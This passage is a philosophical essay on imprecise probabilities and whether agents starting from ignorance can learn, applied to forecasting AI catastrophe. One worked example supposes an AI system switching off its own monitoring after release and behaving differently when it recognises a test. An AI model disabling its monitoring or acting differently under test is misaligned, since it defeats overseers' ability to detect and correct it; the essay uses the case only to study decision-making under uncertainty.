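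An example from the statistician Andrew Gelman, which Gong and Meng discuss, is harder for Smith. The world's greatest boxer fights the world's greatest wrestler, and nobody has any idea who will win. A witness who saw both the fight and a fair coin toss reports only that the coin landed heads if the boxer won and tails if he lost. Dempster's rule then gives a probability of exactly 1/2 that the boxer won. It would have given the same probability if the witness had reported the reverse. Gong and Meng object that if either report would rule out every value other than 1/2, the agent could have ruled those values out before hearing a report.

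Smith defends the same answer in a similar case of White's. He says that a message with a 50% chance of being true is evidence, just as one with a 1% chance would be, and that it supports a credence of 0.5. But most people would call such a message worthless. If a worthless message can justify a credence of exactly 0.5 about the boxer, it is hard to see why the person needed the message, and assigning 0.5 without it is applying the principle of indifference.

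### Can any rule avoid both problems?

Dempster's rule also leads to sure losses, as Gong and Meng show with an old puzzle. A governor picks one of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, at random for parole. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. The guard had to name B if the governor picked C, but could have named either B or C if the governor picked A. A doesn't know how the guard would have chosen in that case. If he would have named B with probability d, then A's probability of parole is now d/(1 + d), which could be anything from 0 to 1/2.

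Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, the value when d is 1. If the guard had named C, the rule would also have given 1/2, but on the assumption that he was certain to name C. Those assumptions can't both be right. Because A's credence in his own parole will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears, a bookmaker can sell him one bet before the guard speaks and another afterwards, and be certain to profit.

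The standard rule never leads to a sure loss, which is why Walley and others regard it as the only acceptable one. Gong and Meng also prove that, under very general conditions, a person who starts from ignorance can't learn by using it. Suppose a person's spread for H runs from 0 to 1, and every member assigns the evidence E a probability of at least some positive number m. Some members assign H a probability as close to 0 as you like, and the probability they assign to "H and E" can't be any higher. Dividing that by at least m still gives a number as close to 0 as you like, so the lower bound for H given E is 0. By the same argument for not-H, the upper bound is 1.

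This proof works even if the members disagree about the likelihoods, unlike the earlier proof for Rinard's urn. It also covers the Dirichlet model when the person misreads 1% of tosses, because every member then gives a *recorded* head a probability of at least 0.01.

Gong and Meng also consider the geometric rule, which uses the lowest probabilities where Dempster's rule uses the highest. It has both faults, since it leaves the full spread unchanged under the same conditions and makes A certain of his execution whichever name the guard gives. So none of the three rules lets an agent both avoid sure losses and learn when starting from ignorance. Using thresholds doesn't remove this tradeoff either, as the lottery shows.

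Gong and Meng think how serious each fault is depends on what the bounds are for. If they are prices at which a person will buy and sell bets, a sure loss is unacceptable, and a wide spread only means that she declines to bet. If they summarise what the data support, as confidence intervals do, a spread that never narrows defeats the purpose, and a sure loss may not matter much. This is fair, but inertia is also a problem for someone who treats the bounds as prices. After seeing four billion green marbles drawn from Rinard's urn, she still can't pay even a cent under the standard rule for a ticket that wins a dollar if the urn is all green.

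## Would weighting the members of the set restore learning?

Someone who discards the worst predictors has to choose a threshold. She could instead keep every member of her set and give more weight to those that the evidence supports better. Her spread might then stay the same while the weights change a great deal. In Vallinder's example, the mystery coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. The spread for heads still runs from 0 to 1, but she may now be more confident that the probability of heads lies in [0.48, 0.52] than that it lies in [0.6, 1].

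Vallinder finds the idea promising but says its details need much more work. The main open question is what the weights mean, because that affects how evidence should change them.

### Putting probabilities on the members

The simplest approach is to treat the weights as probabilities. Lassiter (2019), in *Representing credal imprecision*, proposes a prior over the priors, which gives a hierarchical Bayesian model. When evidence arrives, the agent conditionalizes each member as usual. She also multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member had assigned to the evidence, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The standard rule for sets leaves out this reweighting.

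Suppose a person has two beta priors, the flat one and the stubborn Beta(9400, 600), each with a weight of 1/2. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the two priors yield credences in heads of 0.5 and 0.9. But those tosses were more than 10²⁵⁰ times as probable under the flat prior, so the stubborn prior's weight falls from 1/2 to less than 10⁻²⁵⁰. The weighted average of the two credences goes from 0.72 to almost exactly 0.5.

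Weighting can produce learning even when no member of the set learns. Suppose that for every x between 0 and 1, the set has a member that treats the tosses as independent and gives each one probability x of landing heads. Suppose also that the weight starts out spread evenly over these members. The member at x gives a particular sequence of 500 heads and 500 tails the probability x⁵⁰⁰(1 − x)⁵⁰⁰, so after those tosses the weights follow a Beta(501, 501) distribution.

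That curve has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,003), or about 0.0158. It is very close to a normal curve, so 95% of the weight lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, between 0.469 and 0.531.

| Members with x in this range | Share of the weight before the tosses | Share after 500 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| 0.469 to 0.531 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
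| 0.6 to 1 | 0.40 | less than one in ten billion |

The person began ten times as confident in the range from 0.6 to 1 as in the range from 0.48 to 0.52, but the tosses reversed this. In Lassiter's own example, 150 of 300 tosses land heads, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.444 to 0.556.

### The return of the single number

Anyone with probabilities over the members can average them. If member i has weight wᵢ, the person's overall credence in a proposition A is

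p(A) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(A)

This average is a probability function, and it updates by ordinary conditionalization. After evidence E, member i has weight wᵢpᵢ(E)/p(E) and assigns H the credence pᵢ(H and E)/pᵢ(E). Multiplying the two and summing over the members gives p(H and E)/p(E), the credence in H that a person with the single prior p would reach. In the coin example, p is the flat beta prior. The person therefore has a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads before the first toss, which is the kind of precision that imprecise credences were supposed to avoid.

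Weighting the members also brings back the principle of indifference and its old problem. In Rinard's urn, weighting every starting credence r in the all-green hypothesis equally gives an average credence of 1/2, but weighting every value of r² equally gives 2/3. As with the sides and faces of the boxes, nothing the person knows favours one choice over the other.

Lassiter replies that the average has no special status in the model. It is only the result of averaging over everything else the person is unsure about, and two people with very different beliefs can share the same average. For example, someone with the flat prior and someone who has already seen 500 heads in 1,000 tosses both have a credence of 0.5 in heads. If the next 300 tosses all land tails, the first person's credence falls to about 0.003, while the second's falls only to about 0.385.

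Lassiter makes the same point with soccer. You might give a team a 50% chance of winning because you have watched both sides many times and know that they are evenly matched, or because you have never heard of either. In his model, each team has an unknown skill level, and its performance varies a little around that level. Before any results are known, the expected difference between the two teams' performances is zero, but the actual difference could easily be large in either direction. After each team has won 15 of 30 matches, the expected difference is still zero, but a large difference is now very unlikely. Lassiter adds that hardly anyone asked about two unknown teams is completely ignorant, since most people know that teams differ in skill and that skill affects results.

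This is a good answer to the complaint that precise credences can't represent the difference between ignorance and knowledge. But it is essentially the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's defence of precision, and the flat prior already represents that difference whether or not we describe it as a weighted set.

Joyce also complained that a precise prior commits a person to very specific ways of learning that her evidence doesn't justify. Lassiter accepts that this complaint applies to hierarchical models. He imagines a "superbaby" that has to choose a prior before it has any evidence. It can learn and survive if it picks one arbitrarily, but it will never learn anything if it waits for evidence that favours one prior over the rest. Evolution may have narrowed the options for real babies, but where it hasn't, Lassiter thinks an arbitrary choice is the rational one.

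An evidentialist could object that survival value isn't evidence. Even without that objection, the superbaby case shows only that a learner must assume something, which doesn't have to be a single weighting. An agent using the imprecise Dirichlet model with a prior weight of 2 also learns about the coin, even though their starting credence in heads is completely open. Someone uncomfortable with arbitrary precision could follow the superbaby's advice by choosing that model.

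Weighting also makes a common betting preference hard to explain. Many people would rather bet on an urn with fifty black and fifty white marbles than on one with an unknown ratio, whichever colour they have to bet on. With evenly balanced weights, the average credence in black is 0.5 for both urns, so ordinary expected value gives no reason to prefer either. Lassiter acknowledges that hierarchical models don't straightforwardly explain this preference, though he thinks that supporters of sets haven't produced a satisfactory decision theory either.

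Rafal Urbaniak and Marcello Di Bello also defend probabilities over probabilities as an alternative to sets, and the averaging objection applies to any such view. Defenders can accept the average, as Lassiter does, or use weights that can't be averaged.

### Reliability and confidence

Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, use weights of the other sort. They give each probability function a degree of epistemic reliability, which is higher when more information supports the function. A person making a decision considers only the functions that meet a threshold of reliability, which depends on her attitude to risk. She then chooses the option with the highest minimum expected value across those functions. She doesn't average the functions, so the weights don't give her a single credence.

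But it is hard to say how evidence should change these degrees of reliability. In *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning*, Cattaneo observes that the reliability measure has no clear interpretation or mathematical form. Later writers have treated similar measures either as probabilities, which brings back averaging over the set, or as degrees of possibility.

One way to define reliability is by how well each member predicted the evidence. Every member starts with a weight of 1. After the evidence, its weight is the probability it assigned to that evidence divided by the highest probability any member assigned to it. For the coin with one member at each x, the weight after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is [4x(1 − x)]⁵⁰⁰. This is 1 at x = 0.5, about 0.45 at x = 0.52, and about one in a billion at x = 0.6.

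Equal starting weights do less harm here than they did for Lassiter. The person compares two ranges of x by the highest weight in each rather than by their total weights. Describing the members by x² instead of x changes nothing, because each member keeps its weight under any description. The table gives the range of credences in heads among the members whose weight is high enough to count.

| Lowest weight that counts | No tosses | 5 heads in 10 | 500 heads in 1,000 |
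|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.481 to 0.519 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.466 to 0.534 |
| 0.001 | 0 to 1 | 0.07 to 0.93 | 0.441 to 0.559 |
| one in a million | 0 to 1 | 0.02 to 0.98 | 0.417 to 0.583 |

The person starts with no opinion about heads and gains one at every level. Suppose she has seen 1,000 tosses and is offered a ticket for 45 cents that wins a dollar if the next toss lands heads. If she counts only members with a weight of at least 0.1, she'll buy it, because every member she counts gives it an expected value of at least 46.6 cents. If she counts members with a weight as low as one in a million, the expected value could be as low as 41.7 cents, so she'll decline.

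The economist Brian Hill and the philosopher Richard Bradley (not Seamus Bradley, who proposed the cap on prior weight) have a similar idea that doesn't need numerical weights. They rank a person's probability judgements by how confident she is in them. Each column of the table gives such a ranking. After 1,000 tosses, the person is fairly confident that the probability of heads is between 0.481 and 0.519, and much more confident that it is between 0.417 and 0.583. On Hill's account, she can use the narrow range for a small bet, which requires little confidence, but must use a wider one when the stakes are high.

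A ranking only orders judgements by firmness, so it doesn't determine how they should change. Hill's *Updating confidence in beliefs* (2022) proposes that when new information arrives, a person should keep the conditional beliefs she is most confident in and give up those she is less confident in. The standard rule and maximum-likelihood updating are special cases of this rule. Hill's rule can avoid both inertia and the instant certainty that maximum likelihood produces in Rinard's urn, but how much a person learns depends on how much she is prepared to give up.

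In any of these systems, inertia returns if a decision must take account of every member with a weight above zero. No finite number of tosses reduces the weight of a member strictly between 0 and 1 to exactly zero, so the range for a person who demands complete confidence stays at (0, 1). She needs a cut-off to act on what she has learned, and a fixed cut-off leads to the same choices as the threshold rule that tests members against the whole record. It therefore allows the same sure loss in the lottery. But weights let her use different cut-offs for different decisions without discarding any members.

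These weights also can't help a person with the vacuous prior. The members that gave the evidence probability 1 in advance all have the maximum weight of 1, so even the strictest cut-off leaves her with the full spread of credences.

### Vague credence

Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, uses weights to represent vagueness. If an urn holds 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in an unknown ratio, then on the usual imprecise view your credence that a randomly drawn ball will be blue should be [0, 0.7]. But if you know only that *about* 30 are black, it would be odd for the interval to end sharply at 0.7, or at any other number. Lyon therefore lets functions belong to the set to different degrees, making it a fuzzy set in which membership fades out gradually.

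He stresses that a function's degree of membership isn't a probability, so it isn't the person's credence that the function is the right one. He also regards fuzzy sets, ordinary sets and single functions as imperfect models of the same vague belief. A single number can summarise roughly where the belief lies, and an interval how spread out it is.

Lyon has some evidence that people's beliefs contain information that an interval alone leaves out. He asked 350 people 30 questions about future events, such as whether Egypt would free some detained journalists by a certain date. Each person gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess. Giving more weight to the best guesses of people with narrower intervals improved the group's Brier score, a measure of squared error, by an average of 7.6% compared with weighting all the guesses equally. Using the midpoints of the intervals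 instead of the best guesses improved it by only 4.8%, so where people placed their guesses within their intervals was informative. The experiment didn't test how people learn from ignorance, though, and a precise Bayesian could read the intervals as reports of how firm each guess was.

Rinard objected that fuzzy sets still need sharp boundaries, and that a learner would need an arbitrary lowest credence with a membership above zero. Lyon answers that the whole membership curve represents the belief, so a person can learn if the curve moves, even if its ends stay at 0 and 1. His own credence in rain, for example, is roughly a curve that peaks at 0.8. A barometer reading that is ten times as probable when rain is coming as when it isn't would move the peak to about 0.98.

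As Lyon points out, weighting doesn't restore learning if the curve is flat, meaning that every credence has the same degree of membership. Conditionalizing then changes the individual credences but leaves the curve flat. A flat curve is the obvious choice for total ignorance, and any curve that evidence could change would be partly arbitrary.

A curve with a peak can also get stuck if the members are all the beta priors. Suppose a member's degree depends only on its starting credence in heads and is highest at 0.5, and suppose each credence takes the degree of the highest-ranked member that has it. After 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, members that started at 0.5 have credences everywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on their prior weights. All those credences have the top degree, so the peak has widened into a plateau, and more tosses with the same frequency won't narrow it. Vallinder's theorem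 therefore applies to degrees of membership that ignore how well members predict the evidence, just as it applies to ordinary sets.

Lyon's final answer to the inductive learning problem doesn't depend on fuzzy sets. He assumes that a credence should match the character of the evidence, so vague evidence should produce a vague credence, and without evidence there should be no credence at all. A totally ignorant person then has no credence that could get stuck at [0, 1]. She forms her first credence only when some evidence arrives.

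This would put Ann, who considered the two hypotheses about the urn before seeing any marbles, in the same position as Ben, who considered them only afterwards. Neither would have a credence until the ten green marbles had been drawn, and then both could become almost sure that the urn was all green. But conditionalization can't produce a first credence, because it needs an earlier one to update. Lyon would have to say which credence ten green marbles justify, and he admits he isn't sure what anyone can say about how credences should match evidence. His answer also leaves out people who have some evidence. Someone who knows that the mystery coin has the same chance of heads on every toss isn't totally ignorant, and she still needs some credence about how the tosses will go.

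### What if the weights are imprecise too?

Someone who rejects a single prior as arbitrary could reject a single weighting for the same reason. She might then use a set of weightings, each a probability distribution over the members of the original set.

If the agent includes every weighting, she still can't learn. For the coin with one member at each x, a weighting is a distribution of credence over the possible chances of heads. The near-ignorance prior for the mystery coin already contains every such distribution, and an agent who starts with that prior can't learn. In Rinard's urn, the average credences in the all-green hypothesis fill (0, 1), so the original proof of inertia applies to them unchanged.

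The agent can learn if she restricts the weightings, for example by putting the same kind of bounds on their densities that let a set of priors learn. But then she has to justify the bounds. A weighting over the weightings wouldn't justify them, because it would average out to a single prior again, and a set containing all such weightings would be as inert as before.

Even a single weighting doesn't guarantee learning. Suppose a person considers every probability function over the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses and weights these functions evenly. Her average credence is then the same for every sequence, which, as Carnap pointed out, makes the tosses independent. Lassiter's method worked for the coin because all the members of the set already treated the order of the tosses as irrelevant. To learn from the tosses, this person would have to give more weight to functions on which earlier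 tosses help predict later ones.

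## What follows for someone who refuses to assign probabilities to AI outcomes?

A person who won't give a probability still has to decide how evidence bears on the question, as does a person who weights the members of her set. Someone who says "I won't put a number on an AI catastrophe" may be in the same position as the person at Rinard's urn, or may have no trouble learning, depending on what they believe.

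Someone who refuses to assign probabilities to AI outcomes may just prefer not to publish a number. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance of a disaster this decade, but keeps quiet because newspapers would treat the figure as a measurement. Her credence is precise, and she can conditionalize like anyone else. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, similarly separates what people report from what they believe. If you think AI doom is 40% likely but don't trust the figure much, you may wonder whether to report "35% to 45%", which is a separate question from whether your belief itself is a single number or a range.

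Someone who refuses to assign a probability to an AI catastrophe may have a wide range of credences that leaves out the extremes, such as [0.01, 0.99]. She has no best guess, but she is determinately more confident of a catastrophe than of drawing the only white marble from an urn of a million.

Or they may have the full spread from 0 to 1. The proof of inertia for two hypotheses applies only to them.

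Many people who refuse to assign probabilities haven't settled on any of these beliefs. One way to test whether their credences are maximally imprecise is to ask if any evidence short of proof would make them think a catastrophe more likely than not. If some would, and they update in the standard way, their credences aren't maximally imprecise. If they can't say, they haven't yet described a state of belief that could be inert.

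### A system that might switch off its monitoring

Suppose a company is about to release an AI system. Either the system will switch off its own monitoring during its first year of use (H1), or it won't (H2). Engineers first run it through a series of mock deployments and flag each one in which it tampers with the monitoring. Everyone agrees that each mock deployment has a 50% chance of being flagged if H1 is true and a 5% chance if H2 is true, and that the results are independent on either hypothesis. Each flag then multiplies the odds on H1 by ten.

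| Flags in a row | Credence in H1, starting at 0.5 | Spread for H1, starting at [0.01, 0.99] | Spread for H1, starting at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.092 to 0.999 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.503 to 0.9999 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.990 to 0.999999 | 0 to 1 |

The person with the restricted range learns quickly, but only because every member of her set gives a flag the same evidential weight. Suppose some members give flags no weight, perhaps because they are built on the assumption that the system tampers with anything unfamiliar. If one of these starts at 0.01, it stays there, and the bottom of her spread never rises. If every member makes a flag at least twice as likely on H1 as otherwise, she can learn, but more slowly. It may take five flags to bring the bottom of her spread to 0.24, and eleven to bring it to 0.95.

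### Would the trials change the decision?

The company can delay the release and fix the system, which costs $20 million. If it releases the system as is and H1 is true, it loses $100 million. The delay is worth its cost if the probability of H1 is above 0.2.

DiGiovanni starts with a rule called maximality for making decisions with a set of probability functions. Under this rule, you should prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected value on every function in the set. With the range [0.01, 0.99], the company has no preference at first or after one flag. After two flags, delaying has the higher expected value on every function. A clean trial is 1.9 times as likely on H2, so ten in a row lower the top of the range to 0.14, and releasing the system then has the higher expected value on every function.

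With the full spread, maximality never favours either option, whatever the trials show. A more cautious rule judges each option by the member of the spread least favourable to it. Under this rule, the company should delay, because some members are almost certain of H1. But it should also delay after ten billion clean trials, because some members will still be almost certain of H1. On either rule, the company had no reason to run the trials.

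### Should governments use these probabilities?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Their reason was that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and these estimates don't come with one. They didn't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as a guide for private decisions.

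A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, to a theory, or to her own record of good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor thought all three fail here. No past event is similar enough, and no theory of AI development is as reliable as the physics of asteroid impacts. To argue that judgement fails too, they cited a forecasting tournament from late 2022. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with excellent records.

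They added that a good record on everyday questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but the second never reports one below 1%. By their calculation, it could take about a trillion forecasts to show with the Brier score that the first is better. The number is so large mostly because they assume that the two predict different events. If both predicted the same events, about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, though nobody has that many settled forecasts about catastrophes either.

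The tournament's organisers reported that few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. The participants had precise credences, so this wasn't belief inertia. Evidence about eight times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't would have moved someone from 0.38% to 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation was that there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind. More evidence would fix that for the participants, but it wouldn't help someone with the full spread.

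In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander replied that the uncertainty also applied to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that policies restricting AI development were likely to *increase* existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, he asked, how could they be confident of that? He agreed that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates. His objection is a good one. It also shows that Narayanan and Kapoor didn't have maximally imprecise credences about everything, because someone who calls an outcome likely has an opinion about its probability, even if she won't give a number.

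### DiGiovanni's case for suspending judgement

DiGiovanni's refusal concerns belief itself. He asks whether a campaign to pause AI development would make an existential catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety researchers and governments time to prepare, but it might also come too early to help, or hold back only the careful developers while reckless ones catch up. Someone who has thought hard about this may be unable to say whether a pause is more likely to help than to harm, less likely, or equally likely. DiGiovanni thinks she can reasonably decline to choose among the three. He represents her belief with a range such as [0.45, 0.65], though he doesn't claim this is the right range for the question.

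He imagines that an open letter calling for a pause grows from about 34,000 signatures to 40,000. The new signatures slightly support a pause, but someone who had no idea before whether it would help should still have no idea. This is easy to confuse with inertia, but stronger evidence can overcome it. If the credences range from 0.45 to 0.65, evidence only 1.22 times as likely if a pause helps than if it doesn't would bring them all to at least 0.5. Evidence 1.86 times as likely if a pause doesn't help would bring them all to 0.5 or below. With the full spread, no finite likelihood ratio would do either.

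DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends the argument to people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone, including people in the distant future. They can't conceive of many of the futures their actions might affect, so he thinks they can't compare the total consequences of any two strategies. They can still choose on other grounds, such as honesty or duties to people alive now.

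DiGiovanni argues that this reasoning doesn't lead all the way to (0, 1), because evidence isn't the only thing that can limit a prior. Occam's razor, the principle that you should favour hypotheses that posit less, counts against the idea that whatever has made the sun rise every day will suddenly change tomorrow. So it supports priors narrower than (0, 1), even if the exact endpoints are arbitrary. He therefore doesn't accept the rule behind Vallinder's global inertia, that a person must keep every function her evidence allows.

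Occam's razor is a good reason to give little credence to the hypothesis that a device makes a coin land heads exactly 1,000 times and then tails. It helps less with the AI system, because neither "it will switch off its monitoring" nor "it won't" is obviously simpler. DiGiovanni also concedes that judgements of simplicity are often indeterminate. A person might need some other principle to justify starting at 0.01.

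In *AMA* (2026), a question-and-answer session held in July, a participant asked DiGiovanni which functions belong in the set. He said that nobody has a complete standard. He suggested setting credences much as a precise Bayesian would, and including all the candidates whenever the choice among them seems arbitrary. Someone who applied this to the mystery coin could easily end up inert. A cap of 1,000 on the prior weight seems no better than a cap of 2,000, which seems no better than 4,000, and someone who kept adding priors for this reason would end up including them all. DiGiovanni could say that the weights become unreasonable at some point, with no sharp line, but he would need a reason for thinking so.

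He thinks that enough information and good enough models could, in principle, end ignorance about the far future. But he thinks the standard is very high, and that successfully forecasting the next few years wouldn't show that anyone had met it.

### What have his critics said?

DiGiovanni quotes a critic, Lewis, who points out that people who give precise forecasts on hard geopolitical questions do better than chance. Lewis infers that similar guesses about which actions do good should be better than nothing. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence that this skill extends to the far future. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out.

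In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum published the results of a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition drew 76 essays and that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, hadn't significantly changed their minds.

Elliott Thornley won first prize for arguing that people with imprecise credences can rule out more options than DiGiovanni allows. For example, suppose the company could also make a quick fix that costs $15 million and reduces the loss from H1 to $45 million. On some probability functions in the company's set, the quick fix has a higher expected value than releasing the system as it is, and on others it has a higher expected value than the delay, but it isn't the best option on any of them. A lottery with a 40% chance of an immediate release and a 60% chance of a delay has a higher expected value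 than the quick fix on all of them. So even a company with the full spread has a reason to reject the quick fix. It still has no way to choose between releasing and delaying, and the trials still can't help.

Magnus Vinding objected that under maximality a single dissenting member can overturn a verdict, and proposed that preferences should come in degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected-value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. A result above 1 means that every member agrees. The preference for the delay over the release starts at about 0.6, both for [0.01, 0.99] and for the full spread. After two flags, it rises to about 2.2 for the restricted range. For the full spread it stays at 0.6 however many flags there are, so the inert company gets an answer, but one that does not depend on the evidence.

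Another entry is *The Learning Trap* (2026), which its submitter says was written entirely by the AI model Claude Fable 5. It reports a simulation in which agents could try any of ten interventions of unknown value or do nothing, over 500 steps. One agent had a set of priors and acted only if an intervention looked good under every prior in the set. It never acted in 300 runs, so it never received any evidence. A second agent had the same set but picked at random among the options that maximality allowed, and it did about as well as a precise Bayesian.

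The first agent's problem was a lack of data. Its priors had a fixed variance and means within a limited range, so 20 observations of one intervention would have narrowed the range of its estimates from 3 to 0.5. An agent with belief inertia would have learned nothing even if it had acted. DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended doing nothing by default, and that real people don't know whether they'll have enough time to benefit from exploration. According to the essay itself, a precise best guess did no better than a coin flip in a one-off decision with balanced evidence and no feedback.

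### What could stand in for repeated trials?

An agent who uses the imprecise Dirichlet model can start with a full spread and still learn, but only by counting similar cases. An AI catastrophe that ends human civilisation could happen only once, so before it happens there are no cases to count, and the agent's spread stays at (0, 1).

To use the model, someone would have to treat the catastrophe as one case in a larger class. Suppose she decides that advanced AI is exchangeable with 20 earlier technologies, none of which caused a global disaster. With a prior weight of 2, her spread becomes 0 to 0.09. If she counts 200 inventions instead, it becomes 0 to 0.01. If she thinks the right comparison is with 20 animal species that met a more capable competitor, five of which died out, it becomes about 0.23 to 0.32. Her spread depends almost entirely on which class she chooses, and the model provides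 no way to choose one. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that classes like these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A theory that connects small events to large ones could replace the missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. Doing the same for AI would require a reliable relationship between minor incidents and catastrophes, and the assumption that it still holds for systems much more capable than today's.

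The company can repeat its mock deployments, unlike the first year of use. It still needs a source for the two probabilities of a flag, 50% and 5%, such as earlier systems whose later behaviour is known. To use those systems, it must assume that the new system resembles them and doesn't behave differently because it recognises a test. The company also needs a limit on its starting credence, since a fallible test can't change a full spread.

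Precise forecasts of one-off events change with the news. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. The invasion doesn't prove that any of these figures was right, and each figure combines many people's opinions. But a single person who went from 34% to 70% by conditionalizing would have treated those eight weeks of news as about 4.5 times more likely if Russia was going to invade than if it wasn't.

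The same news would have moved a person with the range [0.01, 0.99] only to about 0.04 to 0.998. She isn't inert, but she would need evidence 99 times as likely under one outcome as under the other before every probability in her range gave the favored outcome at least a 0.5 chance. News about AI may rarely be that strong, so she could go for years without an opinion she can act on.
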